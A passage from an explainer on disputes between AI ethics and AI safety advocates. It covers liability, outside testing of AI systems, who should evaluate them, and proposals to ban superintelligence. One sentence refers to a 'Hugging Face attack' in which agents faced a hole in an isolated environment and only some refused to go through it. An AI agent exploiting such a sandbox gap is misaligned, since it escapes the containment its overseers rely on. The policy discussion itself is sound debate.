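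Piper's objection is still somewhat persuasive. If a danger can go from speculative to documented in three years, "it hasn't happened yet" is a poor reason to ignore the next one. The reply is that people predict many more dangers than ever occur. AI ethics researchers can reasonably ask which warnings came with a testable mechanism and which were lucky guesses.

### Remedies both sides accept, and where they part

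Holding companies liable for harm is the least controversial remedy. Gebru wants courts to apply existing laws. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US consumer finance regulator, argued for AI company liability in an opinion article that she discussed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability* (2026). The Future of Life Institute asked for liability in its 2023 pause letter.

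For someone who fears catastrophe, though, liability can only be part of the answer. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, which gives it far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, there would be nobody to sue. This is also why safety advocates distrust the claim, which Johnston found the industry's allies promoting, that liability can replace regulation.

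Both sides also want outsiders to test powerful systems before anyone relies on them. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained at Davos in January that AI companies, unlike drug companies, don't have to run rigorous trials, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Town Hall* (2026). Gebru wants thorough checks before a system is used in military decision-making.

They disagree about who should do the testing. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Gebru told The Paper that METR, an obvious candidate, takes money from effective altruists such as Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, and that its staff belong to the same social circle as the people they evaluate. She would prefer experienced cybersecurity specialists. Shared friends and funders are a good reason for a public body to choose and pay the testers, though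 they don't make METR's findings wrong. The Hugging Face attack called for both kinds of expertise, since a security engineer could have found the hole in the isolated environment and an alignment researcher could have asked why some agents refused to go through it.

The sharpest disagreement is about superintelligence. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence" as they do building a nuclear bomb. Gebru rejects even the milder request to slow down, because it implies that AI can develop only in the direction the companies are already taking. She wants small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks.

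Leahy's law would leave such models legal, and a program that translates between two languages is unlikely to seize power. If everyone built AI as Gebru wants, most of what Leahy fears would never exist. But his law would also allow today's chatbots and the data centres that run them, which Gebru sees as the problem. She would see a law against superintelligence as a ban on something imaginary, and would object to Congress spending time on it.
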